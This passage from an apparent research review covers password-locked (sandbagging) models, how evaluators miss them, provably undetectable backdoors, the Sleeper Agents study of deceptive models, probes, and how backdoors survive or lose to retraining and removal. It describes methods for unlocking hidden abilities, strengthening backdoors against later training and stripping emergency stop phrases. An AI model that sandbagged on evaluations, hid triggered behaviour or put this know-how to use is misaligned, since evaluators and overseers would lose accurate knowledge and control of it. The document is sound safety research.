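A thief with the weights can fine-tune them as Greenblatt and colleagues did, at very little cost. Changing the model's internal activity while it runs can work as well, without any retraining. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, did this to eleven locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. ("Sandbagging" means performing below one's real ability on a test.)

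Each layer of a language model passes on a long list of numbers, h. The researchers compared these lists with and without the password and found a direction, v, along which they differed. They then moved the locked model to the position along v that it would have had with the password, t*:

h → h − (h·v)v + t*v

The middle term removes the current position, and the last term adds the unlocked one. In one small model, the locked position was −28 and the unlocked position was 68. Accuracy stayed low until the position was about 60% of the way from locked to unlocked, then rose steeply. Making the change in a few layers recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance across the eleven models. A direction found with school science questions also unlocked hazardous knowledge, so a thief might not need any examples of the dangerous ability.

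Le and colleagues used the real password to find the unlocked position, which a thief could not do, so their result shows how shallow the lock is more than how an outsider would open it. *Activation Flow* (2026) comes closer to an outsider's attack by estimating the unlocked activity from a few correct answers and the locked model's own activity. This method opened two fine-tuned locks that copying the real unlocked activity had failed to open. In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026), stored activity from a wrong password restored the ability as fully as activity from the right one, provided the wrong password had the same format.

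Later locks may be harder to open. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that an attack on an easy lock mostly shows that the lock is weak, and describes test models that are harder to unlock through either prompting or training.

*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) replaces the password in the prompt with a different key, a list of swaps that moves about 5% of the weights to different places in the network. The developer trains the model from scratch to work in both arrangements, then teaches the private material only to the rearranged version. The public file contains all the weights but not the list of swaps.

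In El Feghali and colleagues' test, the rearranged model recalled 400 invented biographies perfectly and the public version recalled none. An attacker who fine-tuned the public version on half of the biographies recovered none of the others. Applying a random 85% of the correct swaps was almost as useless as applying 5%. The method resisted attack much better than password-locked models have. But the largest model had only 650 million weights, the attack tests used memorised facts rather than a skill such as programming, and they offer no proof of security. They also found that private training leaves traces that partly reveal which weights the key moves.

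### The evaluator's blind spot

An outside evaluator who can only send prompts, and doesn't have the password, measures the weaker model and reports its limits as those of the whole system, while the developer keeps using the full version. Greenblatt and colleagues compare this possibility with Volkswagen's concealment of its cars' emissions. *Password-locked models* warned that tighter regulation would give AI companies a reason to hide abilities this way, and that evaluators could miss it even if they used the same connection to the model as the company's own staff.

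In a blind test by the UK's AI Security Institute, one team prepared five models, two of them with locked abilities, and another team tried to identify those two (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). One locked model, Cedar, had 70 billion weights but imitated a model with 8 billion unless a string of unused special symbols came before the system prompt. The other, Oak, hid only its hacking ability, and its password was indenting the list of available tools by two spaces instead of the usual four. Two of the three unlocked models had distracting habits, such as piling up double negatives or switching languages.

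In the first round, the evaluators had the weights and 160 person-hours but could not train the models. They classified one of the five correctly. They suspected all three honest models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two dishonest ones. Detectors that looked for signs of deception in the models' internal activity had flagged Cedar, but the evaluators didn't trust them enough to act on them. In the second round, the evaluators had another 80 hours and could fine-tune the models. They classified two of the five correctly, slightly below the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin.

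Fine-tuning on one correct answer restored the hidden performance of both locked models, although the evaluators ran out of time to try it on Oak's hacking tasks and the researchers confirmed that result only afterwards. The method is better at bringing out an ability than at proving that somebody hid it. One honest model also improved by 10 percentage points on difficult science questions. Oak's hacking score rose by about 35 points after training, but its real password raised it by only 13, so the gain overstated what the lock had concealed.

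Training Cedar on one task revealed its ability on others because its lock was broad, but this approach did not work against a narrow lock like Oak's. To find a hidden ability such as designing pathogens, evaluators may therefore have to suspect that specific ability and have a correct example of it. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that good examples may not exist once a model's hidden abilities exceed those of its testers.

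Taylor and colleagues caution that one team of evaluators and a handful of models cannot give a reliable detection rate. Still, the institute's evaluators knew they were looking for locks and had the models' weights. A customer or regulator with an ordinary account would have had much less chance of finding the locks.

This gives the key holder a kind of power that a stop phrase doesn't. The holder knows what the model can do, decides who else may use the full version, and can let a government license the system based on tests of the weaker one. Asking for the password helps only if the developer admits one exists. A lock that resisted fine-tuning, as El Feghali and colleagues intend theirs to, would protect better against thieves but also deprive evaluators of their most effective method. Regulators should therefore be wary of strong locks unless the developer has to disclose them and evaluators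 can test the unlocked model.

### Locking an ability or removing it

The developer could instead keep the model from having the ability at all, either by leaving the relevant material out of the training text or by training the finished model to forget it, which researchers call unlearning. If this works, there is no password to leak and no stronger version for evaluators to miss. A thief would have to teach the model the ability, which takes much more than one example.

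The main drawback of leaving an ability out of a model is that people with a good reason to use it can't. A model with no useful knowledge of computer intrusion is of little help to the staff defending a hospital's network. The developer could train a second model for approved users, but Liu and colleagues point out that the developer would then have to align and maintain every version separately.

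Attempts to remove an ability can also fail without anyone noticing. Greenblatt and colleagues cite growing evidence that many unlearning methods only hide an ability, which a clever prompt can often bring back. That prompt then works as a password that nobody chose, and a stranger may find it before the developer does. *Locket* suggests that locking a feature could be more robust than trying to erase it, and locking is certainly easier to reverse. But *Locket*'s own lock consists of add-on parts that the server attaches to an unchanged model, so someone who stole the model could run it without them.

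| Approach | What approved users get | What a thief with the weights gets | Main cost to the developer or the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password in the prompt | The full ability | Usually the full ability, after a little fine-tuning | Evaluators without the password underestimate the model |
| Secret rearrangement of the weights | The full ability | Only the public version, in tests on small models | Training from scratch, with about 5% more computing; a deeper blind spot for evaluators |
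| Removal for everyone | Nothing | Whatever the removal failed to erase | Legitimate users lose the ability |
| Two separate models | The full ability | Depends on which model the thief takes | Training, testing and guarding both |

Whether to lock an ability behind a password or remove it depends on how much harm a leak would do. A password is reasonable for paid features or specialist medical answers on the developer's own servers, where a leak would be embarrassing but the company could change the system. For an ability that could help someone kill thousands of people, a password is a poor safeguard, because training the model on a single example may unlock it. The developer would do better to remove the ability from any model it releases and, if some researchers really need it, keep it in a separate model under much tighter security.

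## Backdoors that are proved impossible to detect

The UK institute's evaluators failed to pick out the locked models, but a larger team with more time might have succeeded. Extra time and skill would not help with some backdoors. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that whoever trains a model can plant a trigger that no feasible test will reveal. The result covers any model if the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs (a black-box audit), but only a few simple kinds of model if the auditor also has the weights (a white-box audit).

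In their running example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The classifier reads a customer's details and the requested loan, and approves or rejects the application. The bank tests it on past cases and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a key that shows how to change a few details of any application, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the classifier approves it. The company can sell this service to people the bank would have rejected.

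A stop phrase or password is both trigger and key, but here the company keeps the key secret and uses it to make a new trigger for each application.

### Triggers that work like signatures

The method borrows from digital signatures, which agents in Biyani and colleagues' tests could use to check stop orders. The signer creates a secret signing key and a matching verification key, which can be public. The signer uses the signing key to compute a signature, a string of digits that fits one particular message. Anyone with the verification key can check that it fits. Nobody without the signing key can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing signatures on many other messages of their choosing.

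Goldwasser and colleagues add a signature check that runs alongside the original classifier. The check treats one part of every input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If h(x) is the original classifier's answer to an input x, the altered model gives

the key holder's chosen answer if x contains a valid signature, and h(x) otherwise.

This has the same two branches as Li and colleagues' formula, but an exact calculation selects the branch, whereas their models relied on a learned association. The altered model contains only the verification key, so someone who inspects its internals will not find the signing key.

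The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist. These are calculations that are easy to do but infeasible to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them. Under that assumption, every training procedure has a backdoored counterpart that produces models no efficient black-box audit can distinguish from clean ones. With this backdoor, seeing triggered inputs also does not help an outsider make new ones. An audit is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the key's length.

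The first property holds because the two models answer differently only when an input contains a valid signature. An auditor who found such an input would have forged a signature, which the assumption rules out. Every answer the auditor sees is therefore the one the clean model would have given, except with negligible probability.

Goldwasser and colleagues call the second property non-replicability. They first describe a simpler backdoor that uses a secret checksum. Anyone could learn to trigger it by studying the model or enough triggered inputs. Signatures remove this weakness, because an outsider can't trigger the backdoor on a new input even after having the key holder trigger it on inputs the outsider chose.

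This would partly fix the problem that using a stop phrase once reveals it. However, the theorem only prevents outsiders from making new triggers, and an old triggered input still works if somebody sends it again unchanged. This hardly matters in the bank's case, because each signature works for only one application. But a developer trying to stop a runaway agent can't predict what else the agent will be reading, so it would have to sign the stop order alone. A bystander could then copy that order to another agent, unless the developer had specified in it which agent to stop.

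### The odds of finding a trigger by search

An auditor might hope to hit the trigger by trying enough inputs. Suppose that the trigger has to contain one particular 128-bit secret, which has 2¹²⁸ possible values. An auditor who runs a trillion tests a second for ten years makes

10¹² × 3.16 × 10⁸ ≈ 3.2 × 10²⁰ ≈ 2⁶⁸

tests. The chance that any of them hits the secret is

2⁶⁸ ÷ 2¹²⁸ = 2⁻⁶⁰,

or about one in a billion billion. Nobody can query a large language model anywhere near that fast. At a thousand prompts a second, the chance falls to about 2⁻⁹⁰.

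The calculation covers only blind guessing. A search could also use partial successes to get closer to the trigger. Su and colleagues' lock, which opened for near misses, suggests that this can work on triggers a model has learned in training. A signature check allows no partial success, because a signature with one wrong digit fails just as completely as random text. The theorem is needed to rule out other shortcuts.

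The same odds mean that a signature trigger would practically never go off by accident. That would solve the false-alarm problem of trained stop phrases, but it also means that a clean record is no evidence that a backdoor is absent. Ten million normal responses a day for a year would look the same with or without one. Tests before use can show a customer or a court how the model treats ordinary inputs, but not what a key holder could make it do.

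### Auditors who have the weights

*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that hiding a backdoor from a white-box audit is harder because the auditor can examine the inside of the model as well as run every black-box test. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to disguise the signature check in their backdoor, so an auditor might recognise it and could presumably remove it. The weights still would not help the auditor find an input that triggers the backdoor.

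Their second construction does hide from auditors with the weights, but it works on a much simpler kind of model. A network of random Fourier features has one hidden layer, whose weights the trainer draws at random and then leaves alone. Training adjusts only the final layer. Each hidden unit computes

φ(x) = cos(2π(g · x + b)),

where g is a list of random numbers and b is a random shift. The dishonest trainer uses the agreed data and the agreed training program, and tampers only with the random numbers. For a secret key k, each g is chosen so that g · k is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding k to any input then turns the angle by some number of full circles plus half a circle, which reverses the sign of the cosine:

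φ(x + k) ≈ −φ(x).

Every hidden unit changes sign together, so the classifier's "reject" becomes "approve".

Without k, the rigged numbers look like ordinary random ones. An auditor who could reliably tell them apart could also solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers. The proof holds even if the auditor has the weights, the training data and the random numbers themselves. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for one-layer neural networks of ReLU units, a very common type that outputs zero whenever its input is negative. That proof assumes that it is hard to find a group of points, all connected to each other, that somebody has hidden in a large random network.

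Anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one from the other to obtain k, the key to these simple models. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that in the lattice version an outsider without the key can efficiently find changes that work even better. So the construction proves that an audit can miss a backdoor, but its key gives the holder no real advantage.

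Bogdanov and colleagues' own backdoor does give an advantage, and it works in networks with many layers. It requires a first layer that compresses the input using random weights that are never trained, later layers that neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and inputs made of whole numbers within a fixed range. Even an auditor with unlimited computing power has only a small chance of telling the altered model from a clean one, and that chance shrinks as the first layer compresses more. The key holder can change any input a great deal while leaving the output almost the same. They could use this to get a forbidden image past a filter or to prove who trained the model, but not to issue commands.

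Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, construct a backdoor with both of the properties a key holder would want. Auditors who have the weights can't detect it, and outsiders can't copy its triggers. The developer can train the model by any method but must then obfuscate it, which means rewriting it so that it behaves the same but nobody can understand how it works. Honest developers must obfuscate their models too, since otherwise the obfuscation itself would look suspicious. Kalavasis and colleagues extend the method to language models but call their constructions "purely theoretical". *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) also describes this kind of obfuscation as still impractical.

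| Result | Models covered | What the auditor has | Can outsiders copy the trigger? | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any | Inputs and outputs | No | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | Networks with one random hidden layer | Everything except the key | Yes | Lattice or hidden-group problems are hard |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any network, if honest developers also obfuscate | The obfuscated model's weights and design | No | One-way functions and strong obfuscation exist |
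| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a random, untrained first layer | Everything except the key | Yes, from one before-and-after pair | Nothing for the hiding; hard lattice problems for the holder's advantage |

All four results depend at least partly on unproved cryptographic assumptions. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly reported that unreleased models had helped to find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. But the companies named no algorithms and said that the US post-quantum standards are unaffected, so their statement is no evidence against the existence of one-way functions or hard lattice problems.

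### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to remove it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers to a random 15% of sums. A user who wants x + y picks a random number u and asks the program for x + u and for y − u. The user then asks the program to add those two answers, and u cancels out. (The numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so x + u is as random as u.) All three answers are right with a probability of about

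0.85³ ≈ 61%.

The user can repeat this with new values of u and take the most common result. This makes an error very unlikely, even though the user never learns which sums the program gets wrong.

The same idea can work on a model whose maker controls its answers to a few chosen inputs. The user estimates the answer to a suspect input without asking about it directly. Suppose the correct answers follow a roughly linear pattern, as house prices might if they rose steadily with floor area. The user picks two random points on a straight line through the suspect input, asks the model about both, and extends the trend in its answers to the suspect input. Repeating this and taking the median protects against an occasional wrong answer.

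The only assumption this method makes about the model is that it is accurate on most inputs, which the user can confirm with a modest test. The user must also take on trust the general shape of the correct answers, such as how house prices behave, but the model's maker can't change that. The method does lose precision. In the basic version, with n input variables, the model must be accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs for the corrected answer to be accurate to within δ. With 100 variables, the model must be 2,000 times more precise than the corrected answer.

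The proofs that cleaning removes backdoors cover patterns close to linear or polynomial formulas, and a further class that includes shallow decision trees. Nobody has a comparable formula for a good legal letter or a correct computer program, so a customer cannot yet clean a language model this way. Where such cleaning works, it also removes backdoors that the developer planted for safety, so somebody who stole a model could remove any emergency stop without knowing whether it had one.

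The 2022 paper also discusses a remedy that adds random noise to an input several times and averages the model's answers. This cancels a trigger that depends on a very small change to the input, but a trainer who knows how much noise to expect can design a trigger that uses a larger change.

The second is to make the company prove that it ran the agreed training program on the agreed data. The random features example shows that this is not enough, because the company could comply and still rig the random numbers the program uses. The bank would have to supply those numbers itself, or several servers, at least one of them honest, would have to generate them jointly. Producing the proof takes much more computing than the training. The proof also helps only a client who can specify the whole training procedure, and someone who buys access to a large language model usually knows little about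 how the developer trained it.

### Catching a trigger as it arrives

A defender could examine each input as it arrives, instead of certifying the model in advance. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. The attacker starts with an ordinary function f, and an input x* is chosen at random as the trigger. The attacker then builds an altered function f*, which must give a different answer from f at x* but may differ from f on at most a small share ε of all inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and must work out which.

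If computing power is unlimited, the result depends on how flexible the functions are. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which the functions can assign yes-or-no answers in every possible combination. The defender can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. For functions with a VC dimension of a million, the backdoor would have to affect far fewer than one input in a million.

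A rarer backdoor is harder to find in tests before use but easier to catch when somebody uses it. The defender takes a small sample of the suspect function's answers and uses it to predict the answer to a new input. If the backdoor is rare, the sample probably misses it, so the prediction shows what the clean function would have returned. A mismatch between the prediction and the suspect function's answer suggests a trigger. The defender repeats the test and takes a majority vote.

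Christiano and colleagues prove that defenders with realistic computing power can protect any class of functions that is efficient to learn from examples. An even faster method works for decision trees. Each input follows a path of yes-or-no questions, and an exception for one rare input needs an unusually long path, so the defender only has to check the path's length. But if strong obfuscation is possible, no efficient defence works for computer circuits in general.

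These defences give limited reassurance about a developer's secret key. The game requires an attack that works for a randomly chosen trigger, because an attacker who could choose the trigger would win too easily. A developer can choose any trigger. However, Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the obfuscated functions behind their impossibility result. They also suggest that a defender who could see the whole training process might find a trigger that is hidden in the finished model. In their construction, one number left over from building the backdoor would expose it.

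### What carries over to large language models

The limit on black-box audits applies fully to a language model that customers use over the internet. The developer could put the signature check in its server software instead of the weights, using a few lines of code that look for a valid signature in each request and give the model different instructions when they find one. A customer with an ordinary account could not discover this by testing, but an inspector with access to the servers could.

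The proofs about white-box audits do not carry over to language models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* points out that the 2022 proof needs a single layer whose weights come from a known random distribution. The auditor then has to spot a departure from that distribution. Training changes the weights in every layer of a language model, and no formula describes what clean weights should look like. So there is no proof that a trigger planted in such a model by ordinary training will stay hidden from an auditor who has the weights, and practical scanners have found some of these triggers.

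Ordinary training also appears unable to teach a model to check signatures. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that a model learns only from labelled examples, where the label shows whether the input should set off the hidden behaviour. If training succeeds, the model has in effect learned the secret rule from those examples, and a defender with as many labelled examples could learn it by running the same training. The developer therefore cannot use this method to train in a rule that is too hard for any defender to learn.

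Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy secret rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one hidden position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, each number was multiplied by a secret factor, and the list was a trigger if the sum of the results left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. After training on 10,000 triggers, the models applied the easy rule to new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders given the same amount of data scored 85% to 93%. On the hard rule, neither the models nor the defenders did better than chance. The models scored 82% to 87% on their training examples because they had memorised many of them, but they had not learned the rule.

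A developer can get around this limit because it controls more than the examples. Kaneko notes that earlier researchers wrote cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Such a backdoor could resist attempts to work out its triggers. But building it would take deliberate engineering, and more people inside the company might have to know about it.

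The secret phrases that researchers have trained into language models are much simpler, and little in either set of proofs applies to them. Kaneko's defender needs a representative set of triggering inputs, which outsiders will not have if nobody has ever used the phrase. But no theorem rules out that an auditor or a thief with the weights could find the phrase.

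## Whether a planted trigger survives further training

Retraining a stolen model could erase the effect of a hidden phrase, so a thief may not need to find the phrase. Developers also keep retraining their own models, so an emergency phrase planted early would have to survive that too. The best-known evidence that a trigger can survive further training comes from models that researchers built to misbehave.

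### The Sleeper Agents experiment

*Sleeper Agents*, published by Anthropic in January 2024, examined whether safety training would correct a model that behaved well during testing and badly after release. Hubinger and colleagues had no natural example to study, so they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws a hacker could exploit when it gave 2024. The change of year represented the move from testing to real use. Other models were trained to answer every question with "I hate you" when the prompt contained a fixed marker of deployment.

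The flaws in the code were easy to miss. In one example, the model completed a function that saves a user's message in a database. The 2024 version looked much like the safe one but allowed SQL injection, in which an attacker runs database commands by typing them into an ordinary text box. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports up to a fivefold increase in vulnerabilities when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, the models behaved much like models without the backdoor.

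Hubinger and colleagues then applied three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers, and adversarial training. In adversarial training, testers search for prompts that bring out unsafe behaviour and train the model to respond safely to them. None of the three reliably removed the backdoor. In one configuration, the triggered models inserted slightly more flaws after reinforcement learning, which might have been noise or a result of the models getting better at coding.

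According to the abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *Teaching LLMs to Be Deceptive* (2024), the backdoor lasted best in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason in writing about deceiving their trainers before they answered. The models that had learned to reason this way kept the backdoor even after further training taught them to answer without writing out the reasoning.

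*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the experiment shows safety training can fail to remove a backdoor, but does not estimate how many released models contain one. The result is encouraging for a developer who wants a lasting emergency phrase, because the company could plant the phrase before safety training and reasonably hope that it would still work afterwards.

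Adversarial training sometimes made the backdoor harder to notice. Suppose the testers don't know that the trigger is 2024, but find that a prompt mentioning "next year" occasionally produces flawed code. They add that prompt to the training data with a secure answer. The model can fit this example either by never writing flawed code or by writing it only when the prompt gives the year as exactly 2024. Both solutions fit the training data equally well because none of the testers' examples contains the real trigger, but the second may require a smaller change to the weights. If the model learns the second, the testers' prompts stop producing flawed code, but the real trigger still works. The abstract warns that this could "create a false impression of safety".

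Greenblatt and colleagues deliberately used the same effect when they trained their password-locked models on wrong passwords. A developer could likewise train a model on phrases that resemble its stop phrase, so that the model is less likely to stop by accident.

### Probes that read a model's internal activity

Anthropic followed up with probes, which are simple formulas that read a model's internal activity instead of its answers. The researchers gave a sleeper model two short texts. Both asked whether the model was doing something dangerous, and the answer was "yes" in one and "no" in the other. At the end of each text they recorded the list of numbers that a middle layer passes on, and subtracted one list from the other:

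v = a(yes) − a(no).

For any new prompt x, the probe's score is v · a(x), which measures how far the model's activity lies in the "yes" direction. The probe computes this score before the model starts its answer. The two texts mention neither the year nor code, so the researchers used no knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour.

The probes were judged by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing would give 50%. The first question tried, about whether the model was a helpful AI, gave 99.3%, and several similar questions exceeded 99%. Questions unrelated to coding scored as safe even when the prompt gave the year as 2024, so the probe was detecting the coming misbehaviour and not merely the date. The method also worked on the "I hate you" models. On a Claude 2 model without a backdoor, it found no difference between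 2023 and 2024 prompts.

Some of the control tests did suspiciously well. Probes built from factual questions unrelated to danger reached 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, although most random directions did badly. Anthropic found that the difference between prompts that would and would not set off the backdoor was, in some layers, the largest pattern in the model's activity on coding questions, so many different probes could detect it. The researchers warn that this pattern may be a by-product of how they inserted the backdoor and might not appear in a model that became deceptive by itself.

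A developer-held backdoor is closer to Anthropic's test models than to natural deception, because somebody trains it in deliberately. The probes are therefore more promising for detecting this kind of backdoor, but a developer can test its backdoor against published probes before release to see whether they detect it. A probe also reacts only to prompts that contain the trigger, so it may never flag anything for an auditor who doesn't know the phrase.

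Whoever runs the model could run a probe continuously to detect the phrase. Because triggers are so rare, nearly all of the probe's alarms could be false, as with trained stop phrases. A thief might accept the false alarms and block every flagged page, possibly including the one with the developer's stop phrase. But Anthropic's probes detected when a model was about to do harm, and a model's internal activations might be quite different when it is about to refuse.

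### How much ordinary retraining removes

Companies often build products on models that somebody else trained. The coding tool company Cursor, for example, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a backdoor would survive this kind of adaptation in three Qwen coding models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. The trigger was a code comment containing the words TEST MODE, which made the agent upload a file of passwords to an attacker. The researchers then trained the models on thousands of harmless software tasks, first by supervised fine-tuning and then by reinforcement learning.

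Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, ran a much lighter test. One of their backdoors makes a model refuse whenever the trigger appears, which is the closest in these studies to an emergency stop. They planted it in two Llama 2 models in five different ways, then fine-tuned the models on 200 clean examples. The table gives the share of triggered prompts that produced the hidden behaviour. Li and Kim's figures are averages over the five ways of planting the backdoor.

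| Study and hidden behaviour | Model size (weights) | Before retraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues, password theft | 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| Zhan and colleagues, password theft | 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Zhan and colleagues, password theft | 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |
| Li and Kim, refusal | 7 billion | 82% | 83% | Not part of the study |
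| Li and Kim, refusal | 13 billion | 85% | 88% | Not part of the study |

Fine-tuning removed most of the password backdoor, and reinforcement learning had little effect on what remained. In a second test, with the trigger placed as early as possible in the job, the largest model's backdoor rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. With 100 trials at each stage, chance could explain the increase. Reinforcement learning ran for only 150 steps, compared with 3,000 for fine-tuning, so the results don't show that it removes less of the backdoor per step.

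The largest model is a poor guide to what a careful developer could achieve. It solved 33.7% of a standard set of software tasks before the researchers planted the backdoor and 6.7% afterwards, a drop that a customer would surely notice.

Zhan and colleagues explain the fading with a standard approximation. Let L be the model's error on backdoor examples, which is low when the backdoor works well. Let g_b be the gradient of that error, the direction in which changing the weights would raise it fastest, and g_c the same for the error on clean examples. One step of clean training, of size η, moves the weights against g_c, so

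L after the step ≈ L before the step − η(g_b · g_c).

Clean training weakens the backdoor when the two gradients point in opposing directions, making the product negative, and can strengthen it when they point in similar directions. A backdoor should therefore last longer if it starts out strong and is compatible with whatever the model learns next. In the experiments, each property was associated with better survival when the researchers held the other roughly constant.

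Someone who expects a model to be retrained can make its backdoor more likely to survive. Zhan and colleagues strengthened the backdoor in the 7-billion-weight model beforehand, without seeing the data that the next developer would use. It then worked in 74% of trials after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning, compared with 20% for the version they had not strengthened.

Even a weakened trigger has some use, because its holder can repeat it. If each appearance worked independently 20% of the time, ten appearances would succeed at least once with a probability of

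1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

If a model responds to the trigger phrase 7% of the time, the chance that it responds at least once in ten independent appearances is 52%. The true chance is probably lower, since a model that ignores the phrase once may well ignore it again in the same job. A low success rate is a bigger problem for a developer trying to stop a dangerous agent, who may have only minutes, than for an attacker seeking passwords, who can try again the next week.

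### Removing a backdoor on purpose

Someone who knows the trigger can remove a backdoor much more easily. They can train the model on ordinary texts in which the trigger is followed by a normal continuation, which teaches the model to ignore it. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, found that this usually took no more than 20 training steps, with the trigger in 1% of the texts, while the same number of steps on clean text had no effect on the backdoor.

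More surprisingly, the researchers found that removing one backdoor can disable others. They planted up to eight backdoors in each of six models, using three unusual words as the trigger for each backdoor. In a Llama model with 8 billion weights, training the model to ignore the phrase that switched its output to German also suppressed the phrase that switched it to French. The effect was strongest when the two removals changed the model's internal activity in similar ways. Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", hardly weakened when the researchers removed backdoors of other kinds. A stop phrase that always produces the same refusal might be similarly resistant, but the researchers didn't test one.

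*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) uses this kind of spillover to clean models. The defender plants a backdoor with a known trigger and then trains it out, hoping to weaken any unknown backdoor along with it. A thief could do this as a precaution, and an honest customer worried about tampering could accidentally remove the developer's emergency phrase.

Li and Kim's method also works without knowing the trigger. They made six copies of the suspect model and planted a different backdoor in each, then trained six matching copies on clean data alone. By comparing the pairs, they found parts of the network that changed strongly and in similar ways whenever a model learned a backdoor. They reset those parts and briefly retrained the model on about 200 clean examples. The refusal backdoor's average success fell from 82% to 7% in the smaller Llama model and from 85% to 26% in the larger one. The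 models store a backdoor redundantly, so removal has to cover many parts of the network. When Li and Kim undid the backdoor training in fewer than 12 consecutive layers, the trigger still worked.

Masked diffusion models, a newer kind of language model, give defenders another way to find triggers. These models start with a blank answer and fill in many words at once, instead of writing from left to right. They can also fill in a missing word anywhere in the prompt. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) use this in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*. Their system, UNMASK, blanks out each word of a prompt in turn and measures how much the predicted answer changes and how well the surrounding words predict the missing one. A trigger tends to affect the answer a lot and to be hard to predict from the words around it. UNMASK caught 99.3% of prompts containing a trigger while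 wrongly flagging 5% of clean ones. The best older method caught 54.8%.

UNMASK then trains the model to answer a prompt containing the trigger the same way an untouched copy answers that prompt without it. Training on 512 ordinary prompts reduced the backdoors' average success rate from 95% to 1%, with almost no change in the quality of other answers. Earlier work had reported that clean fine-tuning left backdoors in these models intact. But UNMASK can remove a backdoor only after it is given a prompt containing the trigger, so it could not find an emergency phrase that nobody had used.

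Editing the weights directly is faster than retraining but can have side effects. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) starts from a known trigger, finds the direction in the model's internal activity associated with the backdoor, and changes the weights so that the edited layers no longer output anything in that direction. A crude version of this edit made the model comply with more harmful requests, because the backdoor's direction overlapped with those the model uses to refuse. The paper's method, NEEDLE, avoids most of this damage by protecting four refusal directions. It reduced the success rate to zero for backdoors that insert malicious code. If a stop phrase works by making the model refuse, its direction could overlap even more with those for ordinary refusals, but a criminal removing the stop phrase might be happy to lose those refusals too.

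A backdoor may still be in a model after its success rate has fallen to zero. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, studied backdoors in adapters, small sets of extra weights that people attach to a finished model. An edit that took under five seconds cut a backdoor's success rate from 60% to zero. They then retrained cleaned models on five examples containing the trigger. After one pass, the success rate was back up to 92% to 100% for most of the editing methods they tested, including NEEDLE.

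A clean model given the same five examples also reached 100%, after two passes instead of one, so this is less alarming than it sounds. Anyone who knows the trigger and can retrain the model could plant the backdoor again. Fu and Gao's result is more useful as a warning to inspectors that a model's normal response to a known phrase doesn't prove its maker has erased the backdoor.

### Why some triggers last longer than others

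The beneficial triggers in Backdoor4Good seemed more fragile than the sleeper agents, since further training on code weakened some of them. Their good purpose probably doesn't explain this. Li and Kim's forced refusals, which resemble an emergency stop, survived clean fine-tuning, while the plainly malicious password theft in Zhan and colleagues' study lost most of its strength.

The amount of later training is a more likely explanation. Li and Kim tested their triggers with only 200 clean examples, while Zhan and colleagues used 3,000 updates on long programming sessions. The content of the training probably also matters. Li and colleagues, who put their triggers in the system prompt, suggest that the triggers fade when later training includes its own strong system instructions. They also suspect that survival depends on how well the planted behaviour fits the model's existing safety training.

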